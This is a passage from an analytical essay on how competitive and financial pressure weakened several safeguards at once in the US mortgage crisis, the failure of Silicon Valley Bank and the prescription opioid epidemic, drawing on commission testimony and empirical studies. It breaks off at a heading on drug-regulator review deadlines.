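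Securitisation alone also cannot explain the timing, because it was already common by 1993. Lenders securitised 65.3% of new mortgages that year and 67.6% in 2006, as Bubb and Kaufman point out. The change was in the subprime market, where lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. The securitised share of those loans rose from less than 30% in 1995 to more than 80% in 2006, according to Keys and colleagues.

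### The loans that Clayton rejected

An investment bank that was buying a pool of loans usually had someone inspect a sample, and many hired Clayton Holdings, a Connecticut firm. Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, described the procedure to the commission (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). The bank chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool. Clayton's underwriters compared each loan with the lender's own guidelines and with any limits the bank had set. They earned a fixed fee per loan, whatever they found.

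Between January 2006 and June 2007, Clayton inspected more than 910,000 loans. HuffPost reported that 54% met the guidelines and another 18% fell short but had a compensating strength, such as a large down payment. Clayton rejected the remaining 28%, but the banks accepted 39% of those anyway. The share of rejected loans that each bank accepted, or "waived in", ranged from 29% at Goldman Sachs and Washington Mutual to 51% at JPMorgan, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

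Keith Johnson, Clayton's president at the time, told the commission that banks often did this to keep the lender's business. If a bank rejected too many loans, the lender could sell its next pool to a competitor. Large lenders also used their bargaining power to get smaller samples. Some put rejected loans into a later pool and hoped they would not be sampled again. Fremont Investment & Loan's policy was to keep offering a loan until buyers had rejected it three times.

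A rejected loan would not necessarily default. Beal said that some faults were serious, such as a missing appraisal, but others were as slight as a credit score of 640 when the guidelines required 650. She also told the commission that banks had added their own stricter guidelines as lenders' standards fell, which would lead to more rejections and perhaps more waivers. Under questioning, she acknowledged that Wall Street firms might have waived in as many as a million faulty loans, HuffPost reported. That figure assumes that the uninspected loans were as bad as the sample. Banks sometimes sent Clayton the loans that worried them most, so the true number could be much lower.

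The banks knew what Clayton had found in the loans it rejected, so they cannot say that lenders had deceived them about those loans. They used the findings to negotiate lower prices but left them out of the prospectuses they gave to investors. This is evidence against a simple cascade in which each firm trusted the one before it, at least in the part of the chain up to the banks.

### Why ratings were too high

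Rating agencies did not inspect individual loans, but Johnson's testimony suggests that bad information from lenders and banks was not the only reason they failed. He said that he had offered the agencies Clayton's results, and that they thought the data "great" but did not want it, presumably because it would have led to lower ratings and lost business. Johnson was trying to sell them a product and was giving his own reading of their motives, but studies of the ratings point in the same direction.

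Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, examined what happened when Fitch became a stronger rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which had long dominated the business. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries.

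Where Fitch's share was higher, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. They also predicted defaults less well. When Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

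Accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, which suggests that default was not harder to predict there. Fitch's growth also had no relation to growth in borrowing. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that a reputation for accuracy brings in future business slowly, and is worth less to an agency that expects to share that business with a rival.

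However, their evidence comes from corporate bonds. Fitch was already a large player in mortgage securities before the boom, so no similar change occurred there, and Becker and Milbourn warn against applying their result directly to the crisis. They also cite research on stock analysts in which competition improved accuracy. Investors who use the analysts' work pay for it indirectly and find out whether a forecast was right much sooner than they would with a credit rating.

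The evidence is more direct for CDOs. The bank that designed a CDO could run the rating agency's software in advance and change the deal until it got the ratings it wanted. If the agency still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Switching agencies would have achieved little for a company issuing bonds, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly every public issue whether or not the company paid. Banks had a kind of power over the agencies that Enron never had, because an agency rating a CDO depended on the bank for both the fee and the data.

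*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared one leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. In the 2009 draft, the agency had usually departed from the model, and 84% of the departures increased the share of the deal rated AAA. The departures added an average of 12.1 percentage points to that share. The 20% of deals that did worst in the model qualified for an AAA share of 42.6% but received 69.4%, while the deals that did best got almost no increase.

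Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for overruling a model, such as an experienced manager running the CDO or an insurer guaranteeing part of it, did not explain the increases. The deals with the largest increases later had the worst downgrades. More than 90% of the AAA tranches that the agency rated before April 2007 met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its published standards, it would have rated the AAA tranches BBB on average, eight steps lower.

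None of this proves that competition was the reason, but *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a later study of CDO ratings by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, found that agencies raised ratings above their model's result when a competitor was using more lenient assumptions. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If banks had only been shopping for the most generous agency, a second AAA should have been a sign of safety. The pattern fits better with agencies matching each other to keep the business.

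### Risk officers who could say no

Banks employed people to stop them from buying bad loans. At Citigroup, Richard Bowen ran a large team of underwriters that checked mortgages before and after purchase. He testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the chief risk officer of the consumer lending business had changed large numbers of his team's decisions from "turn down" to "approved". Bowen repeatedly warned executives. According to HuffPost, traders at many firms in effect ran the securitisation business and earned bonuses that depended largely on volume. A risk officer who refused a pool of mortgages therefore also reduced colleagues' pay.

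Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about seventy of the largest listed US bank holding companies on how much authority their risk officers had. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive with pay close to the chief executive's, and if its board had an experienced risk committee that met often. During the crisis, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, less extreme losses on their shares and higher profits.

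These banks competed in the same markets as the others, so competition did not make this safeguard fail everywhere. However, Ellul and Yerramilli could not run an experiment. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous business, in which case the officer would deserve only part of the credit.

### Supervisors, state laws and the SEC

Supervisors knew about many of the problems. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that from 2004 to 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender Long Beach. These included weak lending standards, poor appraisals and a failure to follow the bank's own policies. The OTS listed them in repeated examination reports but did not force the bank to change.

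Its funding may help to explain why. The OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervised national banks, were funded by fees from the banks they oversaw. Washington Mutual alone provided more than a tenth of the OTS's revenue. A bank could also change supervisor by changing its legal form, a freedom the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called "a race to the weakest supervisor". In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, left the OCC and the Federal Reserve for the OTS.

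Countrywide's change of supervisor is a memorable example, but it does not explain the company's lending well because Countrywide had already made most of its worst loans by then. The threat of leaving could plausibly have made its earlier supervisors more lenient, but that is much harder to document.

The OCC also restricted what the states could do. Several states had passed laws against predatory lending, and Georgia's, from 2002, was among the strictest. In January 2004 the OCC issued rules that exempted national banks from most such laws, arguing that banks operating across the country needed one set of standards. The commission thought that the OCC and OTS had been competing for jurisdiction and had stopped states from curbing abuses. But the rules removed this protection from only part of the market, because they did not cover independent lenders such as New Century, which needed state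 licences and made a large share of the subprime loans.

Federal officials were sometimes stricter than state officials. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners take turns inspecting, on a schedule set by law. Because a bank can't choose its examiner, differences in its grades should reflect the examiners. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed in states where the gap between federal and state examiners was wider.

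If competition for fees or jobs had made state examiners lenient, those who hoped to work for the banks should have been the most lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for this. State examiners seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. The study looked at the general soundness of banks, so it doesn't show whether state laws on predatory lending would have worked. It does show that supervisors can be too lenient for reasons that have little to do with competition between banks.

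Competition between countries had weakened securities regulation long before the boom. The SEC adopted Rule 144A in 1990, partly to make American investment banks more competitive with foreign ones. The rule let large investors trade unregistered securities, and banks later sold most CDOs this way. In 1996 Congress barred the states from overseeing such private sales. For ordinary mortgage securities, issuers filed a general prospectus in advance and a supplement for each deal. A senior SEC official told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that her staff had not reviewed the supplements.

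Law enforcement would have been short of people even if lenders had not been competing. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI moved agents from white-collar crime to terrorism. Chris Swecker, an assistant director of the bureau, warned Congress about mortgage fraud and asked for more money to fight it, but the FBI's leaders, the Justice Department or the White House budget office cut his requests each time.

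### Promises to buy back bad loans

Lenders usually promised to buy back loans that broke the terms of sale or defaulted very early. This promise should have made them careful, but they could keep it only if they had enough money. A lender with little capital could earn fees for years, then fail and leave the buyers of its loans with the losses. New Century received more and more buyback demands as borrowers missed their first payments, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2007.

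Investors could sue the banks that had sold the securities, but prospectuses warned that a "substantial" number of loans might be exceptions to the guidelines. The largest penalties came long after the damage. In 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $13 billion to settle claims that it and two banks it had bought had misled investors about mortgage securities. Competition gave lenders a reason to take the risk, but liability was a weak safeguard mainly because the first firms in the chain had little to lose.

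### Did bankers stop objecting?

Some employees saw the danger and objected, but lacked the power to stop it. Darcy Parmer, a fraud analyst at Wells Fargo, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the bank had funded at least half of the loans she flagged, over her objections. Bowen kept writing warnings at Citigroup. The commission also found that Countrywide executives had recognised that some of their loans could end in "financial and reputational catastrophe" for the firm, but had carried on.

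An experiment suggests that the culture of banking encourages dishonesty. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss could earn them about $20. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but an honest group should report about 50% wins. Employees who had first answered questions about their work at the bank reported 58.2% wins, compared with 51.6% for those who had answered questions about their leisure. People in other industries did not cheat more after thinking about their jobs.

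In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the test with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. Cohn and colleagues' result may be peculiar to one bank or country. They also ran their experiment after the crisis, so it cannot show that norms had declined beforehand. Coffee's objection to blaming the accounting scandals on moral decline applies here too.

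### The commission and its dissenters

Six of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission endorsed its final report. They concluded that the crisis was avoidable and that regulators had ample power but chose not to use it. They also blamed reckless management, heavy borrowing and a breakdown in ethics, and called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". They attributed the agencies' failure to flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid them, the pursuit of market share and a shortage of staff.

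Three of the Republican appointees, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, complained that the majority's account was a litany of everything that had gone wrong (Rooney, *Financial crisis was avoidable*, CNNMoney, 2011). Their *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* lists ten causes instead, starting with a credit bubble that it attributes partly to money flowing in from China and the oil-producing countries. In a statement to the House Financial Services Committee, Thomas described the crisis as a global panic that began when many large banks in America and Europe suffered similar losses on housing at once. The ten causes also include bad ratings and securitisation, so the three differ from the majority mainly on how much regulation could have achieved.

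International comparisons partly support both sides. House prices rose faster in Britain and Spain, which had different rules and lenders, than in the United States, so competition among American firms cannot fully explain the bubble. In Canada, prices also rose strongly but then dipped only briefly. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland attributed the brief dip partly to tighter lending standards. Cheap money seems to have made a bubble likely in many countries, and safeguards affected how much harm it did.

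In *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), Peter Wallison, the fourth dissenter, blamed US government housing policy. He counted 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages, and attributed 19.2 million of them to federal agencies and programmes. These included 12 million he attributed to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had to meet government targets for lending to people on lower incomes. In his account, the shared pressure was political and lowered underwriting standards throughout the market.

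The total depends on a broad definition of a risky loan. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replied that the federal government owned or guaranteed 67% of all mortgages but only 32% of those in serious default. The commission's majority found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had followed private firms into risky lending, largely to regain market share and satisfy shareholders. It also found that the government's targets had contributed only marginally. If the majority was right, competition influenced lending at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac too.

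A shared belief that the risk was low may explain the safeguards' failure as much as competition does. While house prices were rising, a borrower in trouble could sell or refinance, so careless lending produced few losses and each safeguard appeared to be working. At a presentation in June 2005, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee heard the argument that the mortgage system "might bend but will likely not break". Federal Reserve officials earned no fees on loans, so, like the Japanese nuclear regulator before Fukushima, they may have failed largely because they shared the industry's view of the risk.

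The case that competition caused a common-mode failure is therefore strongest for lenders' underwriting, the banks' response to loan inspections, and ratings. The way competition weakened each of these is documented, and people at the banks went ahead after seeing the warnings. Some of the other failures look more like a cascade, in which one failure causes another. Supervisors let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so once the agencies had inflated the ratings, the capital rules failed without any further pressure on the supervisors.

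### Silicon Valley Bank in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds and mortgage securities, most of them with government backing. This time the securities lost value because interest rates rose, not because borrowers were defaulting. Most deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day.

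The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review of its own conduct the following month. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review and put much of the blame on the bank's managers. They had removed protection against rising interest rates, and when their models showed too much risk, they changed the models' assumptions. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but were slow to insist that the bank fix them. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

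The Federal Reserve had also relaxed its requirements for banks of this size after Congress passed a law in 2018 to reduce the burden on smaller and medium-sized banks. The review estimated that, under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 17% short of the easily sold assets it needed in February 2023, which would have forced it to act. Supervisors also told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before criticising a bank, although no written policy required it. Randal Quarles, who had led supervision when the rules changed, denied that he had weakened it.

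If Barr is right, the same political pressure to reduce the regulatory burden on banks weakened both the rules and the supervision. There is much less evidence that it influenced the bank's managers. Their bonuses depended on short-term profits, and the bank's deposits had roughly tripled during a technology boom. The managers' mistakes could have ruined the bank under the old rules too, though supervisors would have had a better chance of stopping them.

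## Prescription opioids in the United States

In January 1996 Purdue Pharma, a company owned by the Sackler family, began selling a painkiller called OxyContin. Its active ingredient, oxycodone, is an opioid, like morphine and heroin. Opioids relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. For decades North American doctors had used them mainly for cancer, surgery and palliative care. In the fifteen years after OxyContin's launch, doctors roughly quadrupled the amount of opioids they prescribed per person and began prescribing them for back pain, headaches and sprained ankles.

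More than 583,000 people died from opioid overdoses in the United States between 1999 and 2020, according to *Responding to the Opioid Crisis in North America and Beyond* (Humphreys, Shover and colleagues, 2022). The report, by the Stanford-Lancet Commission, a panel set up by Stanford University and the medical journal *The Lancet*, describes the origin of the crisis as a "multi-system regulatory failure".

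Purdue developed OxyContin when it faced competition from generics, cheaper copies of existing medicines, according to ProMarket's *OxyContin Academic Marketing*. Its sales representatives earned bonuses that were on average larger than their salaries, according to The Conversation's *How Purdue Pharma helped spark the opioid epidemic*. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that Purdue doubled its sales force between 1996 and 2001 and tripled its marketing spending. Revenue from the drug rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000.

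According to *Drivers of the opioid crisis*, the pressure in this case began with one company's drive to sell one drug, and other manufacturers soon followed its example. In the mortgage market, by contrast, many firms were competing for the same business.

### The claim on the label

An OxyContin tablet releases its oxycodone over twelve hours, so it holds a high dose. Anyone who crushed or dissolved the original tablet got the whole dose at once. Yet the label that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 1995 stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". This claim became central to Purdue's sales campaign. According to *When Public Health Goes Wrong*, there was no evidence that OxyContin carried less risk of misuse than other oxycodone products. *The marketing of OxyContin* (2019) also judged Purdue's safety testing before the launch inadequate.

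The FDA official who oversaw the approval later took a job at Purdue. According to Humphreys and colleagues, federal prosecutors allege that the company paid him three times his government salary. The job does not prove that he expected it in 1995, or that the prospect influenced him. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a similar effect among state bank examiners and found no support for it.

The FDA also had weaknesses that Purdue did not create. Trials of opioids for long-term pain other than cancer last only five weeks on average, too short to reveal much about addiction. One trial that followed patients for a year found that opioids reduced back, hip and knee pain less than drugs such as ibuprofen. Once a drug is on sale, US law leaves most research on its risks to the manufacturer, which may lose sales if it finds risks. Many of the studies the FDA requires start years late or not at all.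 Some critics add that the agency depends partly on fees from drug companies.

### A five-sentence letter about addiction

Doctors' long-standing wariness of strong opioids was a cultural safeguard. To sell OxyContin for common kinds of pain, Purdue had to persuade doctors that few patients would become addicted. It relied heavily on a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

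The letter was five sentences long. It reported four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients who had received narcotics, according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*. These patients were in hospital for short stays, so the result was almost no evidence about the risk for people who take opioids at home for months or years. Purdue nevertheless used it in marketing materials to support the claim that the risk of addiction was "much less than one percent".

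Many medical authors made the same mistake. In 2017 Leung and colleagues published an analysis of every article they could find that had cited the letter. They found 608, according to an editorial in the *BMJ* by the physician William Becker. Of these, 439 (72%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare. The Washington Times (2017) reported that 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Citations increased considerably after OxyContin was introduced.

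Leung and colleagues believed that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that the letter's own author regrets how people used it. The counts measure how far the error spread in medical articles, but not how many doctors prescribed opioids because of it. One of Leung's co-authors, David Juurlink, also served on the Stanford-Lancet Commission, so the two groups' conclusions are not entirely independent.

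The idea of "pseudoaddiction" weakened doctors' caution more directly. The term, from 1989, describes patients who seem addicted because they keep asking for opioids but who supposedly just need more pain relief. A doctor who accepts this idea may respond to a warning sign by raising the dose. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed the concept by 2014. Only 18 added to the theory or questioned it, and none tested it empirically.

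### Pain groups, hospitals and medical boards

Opioid manufacturers also gave money to organisations that doctors and patients trusted. The American Pain Foundation presented itself as an independent advocate for people in pain while repeating the manufacturers' message that opioids had large benefits and small risks. It dissolved after journalists and Congress learned that makers of opioids and medical devices supplied 88% of its budget, according to Humphreys and colleagues.

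The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits US hospitals, and many states recognise its accreditation in law. According to *Recent advances in acute pain management*, it released standards for managing pain in 2000, which included pain scores that patients had to reach before discharge, and in 2001 it declared pain the "fifth vital sign". This encouraged staff to ask about pain as routinely as they checked a pulse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that opioid manufacturers had funded and co-written the Joint Commission's educational programmes on pain. The GAO thought the partnership might have helped Purdue get into hospitals to promote OxyContin.

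State medical boards handle complaints against doctors and influence what counts as good practice. Their national federation wrote opioid guidelines with help from people with extensive ties to the industry, and in 2003 Purdue paid to distribute the guidelines. The federation later stopped taking money from drug companies.

OxyContin was already earning about a billion dollars a year when the hospital standards appeared, so the standards cannot explain why sales took off. They and the medical boards' guidelines are better evidence of why the organisations that might have corrected doctors' prescribing did not.

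Some hospitals limited gifts, paid speaking and visits by sales representatives. In a study of 85 academic medical centres that Humphreys and colleagues cite, such limits were associated with an 8.8% lower volume of opioid prescriptions. Like the banks with powerful risk officers, the centres with limits may already have been more cautious. Companies could also reach doctors without sales visits. In 2020 a medical-records software company paid $145 million over kickbacks from Purdue, which had helped design prompts that promoted OxyContin for unsuitable patients.

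### Distributors and the Drug Enforcement Administration

Wholesale distributors carry drugs from manufacturers to pharmacies. US law required them to report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones, to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the laws on controlled drugs. Humphreys and colleagues found that many distributors knowingly made huge shipments of opioids and did not report them. The distributors earned revenue from these orders and could see how large they were, so they can't blame a misleading label or a misquoted letter.

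When the DEA investigated, distributors hired away some of its key employees to help fight the charges. The agency lost people who knew how to build such cases, and those who stayed saw what they might earn by leaving. Purdue also hired several federal prosecutors who had criticised it, and they then withdrew their criticism.

The distributors also asked Congress to curb the DEA's power to conduct these investigations, and it did so in 2016. The industry had contributed $1.5 million to the campaigns of the 23 lawmakers who sponsored the law. Drug companies had similar influence in the states, where they spent $880 million on lobbying and donations over ten years. Groups that wanted limits on opioid prescribing spent $4 million, although the companies' spending covered all their interests, not just opioids.

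The 2016 law came too late to explain why the DEA had allowed so many pills onto the market. The agency also limits how much oxycodone manufacturers may produce each year, and it raised that limit about fortyfold, from 3.85 million grams in 1994 to 153.75 million grams in 2013. Industry influence may have played a part, but a simpler explanation is that the limit has to leave enough for patients, and the growing demand looked like medical need because licensed doctors were writing the prescriptions. If so, the limit failed in a cascade, as a result of doctors' earlier failure to restrain prescribing.

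### Why the penalties did not restrain sales

Lawsuits and prosecutions gave Purdue little reason to change course while OxyContin's sales were growing. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation into its marketing in November 2001 and closed it about a year later. Purdue paid the state $2 million, less than OxyContin had been bringing in every day since 2000.

In 2007, eleven years after OxyContin's launch, Purdue pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading doctors about the risk of abuse and paid more than $600 million. By 2010 the drug was earning $3.1 billion a year, so the penalty was equal to about ten weeks of sales at that rate. From 2010 to 2013, according to a later settlement with the Justice Department that Alpert and colleagues quote, Purdue told its sales representatives to concentrate on the 30% of doctors who already prescribed the most opioids. Purdue later pleaded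 guilty a second time to federal charges over its marketing, according to 1stOncology's *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor*.

Thousands of state and local governments and other claimants sued Purdue, which filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. By then, the company had paid out much of its money. According to Financial Radars' *Purdue Pharma to Dissolve as Part of Massive Settlement*, members of the Sackler family received about $10.7 billion from it between 2008 and 2018, although they said nearly half went on taxes for the business.

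The Sacklers, who had not gone bankrupt themselves, agreed to contribute to a settlement that would have protected them from opioid lawsuits, including those of people who had not accepted the deal. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan cannot impose such protection on creditors without their consent. Judges were still dealing with the decision two years later, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*. The states then negotiated a new plan. According to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*, creditors can keep the right to sue the family if they accept a smaller payment, and more than 99% of those who voted supported the plan.

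The court approved Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy plan in November 2025, and Purdue stopped operating on 1 May 2026, NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* (2026) reported. The settlement is worth at least $7.4 billion, including at least $6.5 billion from the Sacklers, according to ABC News' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement, by the numbers*. The family paid $1.5 billion at the start and will pay the rest over fifteen years. Most of the money is for treating and preventing addiction, and individual victims will share up to $865 million, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over Purdue's business. HMP Global Learning Network's *Purdue Pharma Bankruptcy Plan Approved* reported that the plan bars the business from marketing opioids, lobbying, or basing bonuses on opioid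 sales.

Humphreys and colleagues estimate that OxyContin earned Purdue and the Sacklers more than $35 billion in revenue. The settlement equals about a fifth of that, and most of the payments come thirty years or more after the launch. An owner who had foreseen all of this in 1996 might still have thought the drug worth selling. Even a larger penalty could not have covered the full harm. The US government estimates that the epidemic cost a trillion dollars in 2017 alone, more than any drug company could pay.

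Purdue could also argue that others were responsible for deaths. In 2018 one of its lawyers blamed doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and third parties who supplied drugs illegally, and stressed that Purdue's products were legal and regulated by the FDA. The FDA's approval therefore gave Purdue an argument against liability as well as a sentence to use in its sales campaign.

### Five states with triplicate forms

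Purdue launched OxyContin across the country at once, so it is hard to separate the drug's effects from those of other changes in the late 1990s. Alpert and colleagues found a way to do so in documents from lawsuits against the company, which showed that Purdue expected to sell little in states with a long-standing rule that required burdensome paperwork.

In California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas, doctors had to use a state form in triplicate to prescribe the most tightly controlled legal drugs, including OxyContin. The doctor kept one copy and the patient took the other two to the pharmacy, which sent one to a state agency. Doctors had to obtain the forms in advance and store their copies for years, and they knew that officials could look for unusual prescribing. California introduced its programme in 1939 and the other states followed between 1961 and the 1980s, so none of the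 programmes was a response to OxyContin.

Purdue's researchers held discussions with doctors before the launch. Those in triplicate states had little enthusiasm for the drug, and only a couple thought they would ever prescribe it. The researchers advised Purdue to promote the drug only in the other states, because doctors in triplicate states would write too few prescriptions to justify a separate marketing effort.

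Alpert and colleagues compared the two groups of states with a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how much overdose deaths rose in each group after the launch, then subtracts one rise from the other:

effect = (rise in states without the forms) − (rise in states with the forms)

Lasting differences between the groups, such as a larger urban population, cancel out, as do national changes that affect both equally. The method assumes that deaths would have followed parallel trends in the two groups if Purdue had never launched OxyContin. The trends were similar from 1983 to 1995, when the triplicate states had the higher death rates.

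By 2000, distributors were supplying more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person to the other states as to the triplicate states. Overdose deaths soon diverged too. The table shows the estimated effect relative to 1991–1995.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without triplicate forms | Increase over the rate expected with the forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
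| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had required triplicate forms at the launch.

A comparison with another painkiller supports this interpretation. For most of the period, the law controlled hydrocodone, the opioid in Vicodin, less strictly, and the triplicate rules did not cover it. Its supply per person was nearly identical in the two groups of states. If doctors in the five states had just been more cautious about opioids, they would likely have prescribed less hydrocodone too.

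Death rates in the triplicate states stayed low long after those states had abandoned the forms, which all had done by 2004. Alpert and colleagues conclude that the lasting difference came from marketing, not from careful habits the forms had taught doctors. Indiana and Michigan dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch, and their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as in states that had never had the forms. Purdue's representatives visited the doctors who already prescribed the most, so states that escaped the first campaign also received fewer visits later. Between 2013 and 2016, the company's payments to doctors for OxyContin were still 44% to 71% higher per person in other states than in the triplicate states.

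This part of the argument is less certain, because Alpert and colleagues had no state-level marketing figures for the launch years and two states are a small sample. The main result is firmer. Four of the five triplicate states are among the largest in the country, but the gap was even wider when the comparison included only large states. No other combination of five states had such low growth in deaths in all three periods.

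The estimate may still overstate how much the forms could have reduced harm nationwide. If Purdue moved sales staff from triplicate states to other states, some of the gap between the two groups reflects extra harm that the move caused in the other states. Purdue could not have made that move if every state had required the forms.

Besides catching bad prescriptions, the triplicate forms reduced the pressure on another safeguard, doctors' own judgement, by making OxyContin less profitable to promote. The forms worked whether or not a doctor believed Purdue's claims about addiction. But Purdue eventually sought to influence the rules on opioid prescribing in triplicate states, and its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a programme to do so. It is unclear whether this hastened the forms' repeal, since Illinois and Texas replaced them with electronic monitoring. By then the forms had protected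 these states during the years when Purdue's marketing campaign was most effective.

### Pain treatment, economic decline and illegal drugs

Many doctors and officials promoted opioids because they thought medicine was neglecting people in pain. Humphreys and colleagues accept that many prescribers were sincere, and list sincere error among the reasons regulators failed to act. The 1980 letter and the idea of pseudoaddiction both predate OxyContin. The movement to treat pain probably explains much of the general increase in opioid prescribing, including the rise in hydrocodone use in both groups of states. It does not explain why OxyContin use and overdose deaths rose so much faster where Purdue expected to make money. The movement was also hard to separate from the sales campaign, because manufacturers funded some of the movement's organisations and teaching.

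The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have drawn attention to "deaths of despair", from suicide, alcohol and drugs, in places where economic and social conditions were worsening. If despair had caused the difference between the states, suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease should have followed the same pattern as overdoses. Alpert and colleagues found little sign of this, and allowing for unemployment did not change their results. They also estimate that OxyContin accounts for about a third of the rise in deaths from all causes since 1998 among white Americans aged 45 to 54, which leaves about two-thirds to other causes. Economic decline also influenced who suffered most, as opioid addiction was more common among unemployed people and in poor areas.

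Illegal drugs caused most of the later deaths. Heroin deaths began to rise quickly around 2010, and from about 2014 dealers added fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, to heroin and counterfeit pills. But about 80% of Americans who took up heroin had started with prescription opioids, and traffickers saw people addicted to those drugs as a new market. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version harder to abuse, and some users switched to heroin. Heroin deaths then rose faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin.

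The illegal supply makes the estimates for 2011–2017 harder to interpret. Fentanyl was rare west of the Mississippi for years after it had reached the east, and three of the five triplicate states are in the west. Some of the gap in deaths in those years may therefore reflect where dealers first sold fentanyl. However, Alpert and colleagues obtained similar results when they allowed each region its own trend, and the gap was statistically clear by 2002, before fentanyl was a factor. Their rough calculation that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996 relies much more on the later years, so it deserves less confidence.

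### Did the safeguards fail together?

Keith Humphreys, who chaired the Stanford-Lancet Commission, has said that manufacturers succeeded partly because regulators, legislators, health systems and health professionals "did not adequately resist them", according to Newswise's *Commission on opioid crisis calls for urgent changes in marketing pharmaceuticals*. This describes a common-mode failure, and how the pressure reached several of the safeguards is well documented. Purdue reached doctors through sales visits and paid for the education and guidelines that might have warned them. Distributors profited from orders they should have reported, and their industry gave money to the lawmakers who weakened the DEA.

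Failure also spread from one safeguard to the next, beginning with the label. Doctors had reason to trust an FDA-approved statement, and the DEA seems to have relied on the doctors. If this had been the only problem, correcting the label should have stopped much of the damage. The FDA removed the claim about abuse in the early 2000s, yet OxyContin's revenue nearly tripled between 2000 and 2010. Other factors may have contributed to this increase. By the time the claim was removed, many patients were dependent and many doctors had formed prescribing habits, and the FDA's 2001 revision of the label also widened the market for long-term use. Still, the increase suggests that Purdue's sales effort could sustain high prescribing without the original claim.

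Other countries offer some clues about which safeguards mattered. Canada has universal health care, a different drug regulator and limits on political donations, but it also had an opioid crisis. Campaign donations therefore can't have been essential to causing a crisis, though they may have made the American one worse. German doctors prescribe opioids at a rate close to Canada's, yet Germany has no evident crisis. Humphreys and colleagues say this is because German patients mostly take the drugs under supervision, while Canadian patients often take them home. German law and professional tradition also generally forbid gifts that could influence prescribing.

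## Speed at the US drug regulator: review deadlines and Covid-19 vaccines

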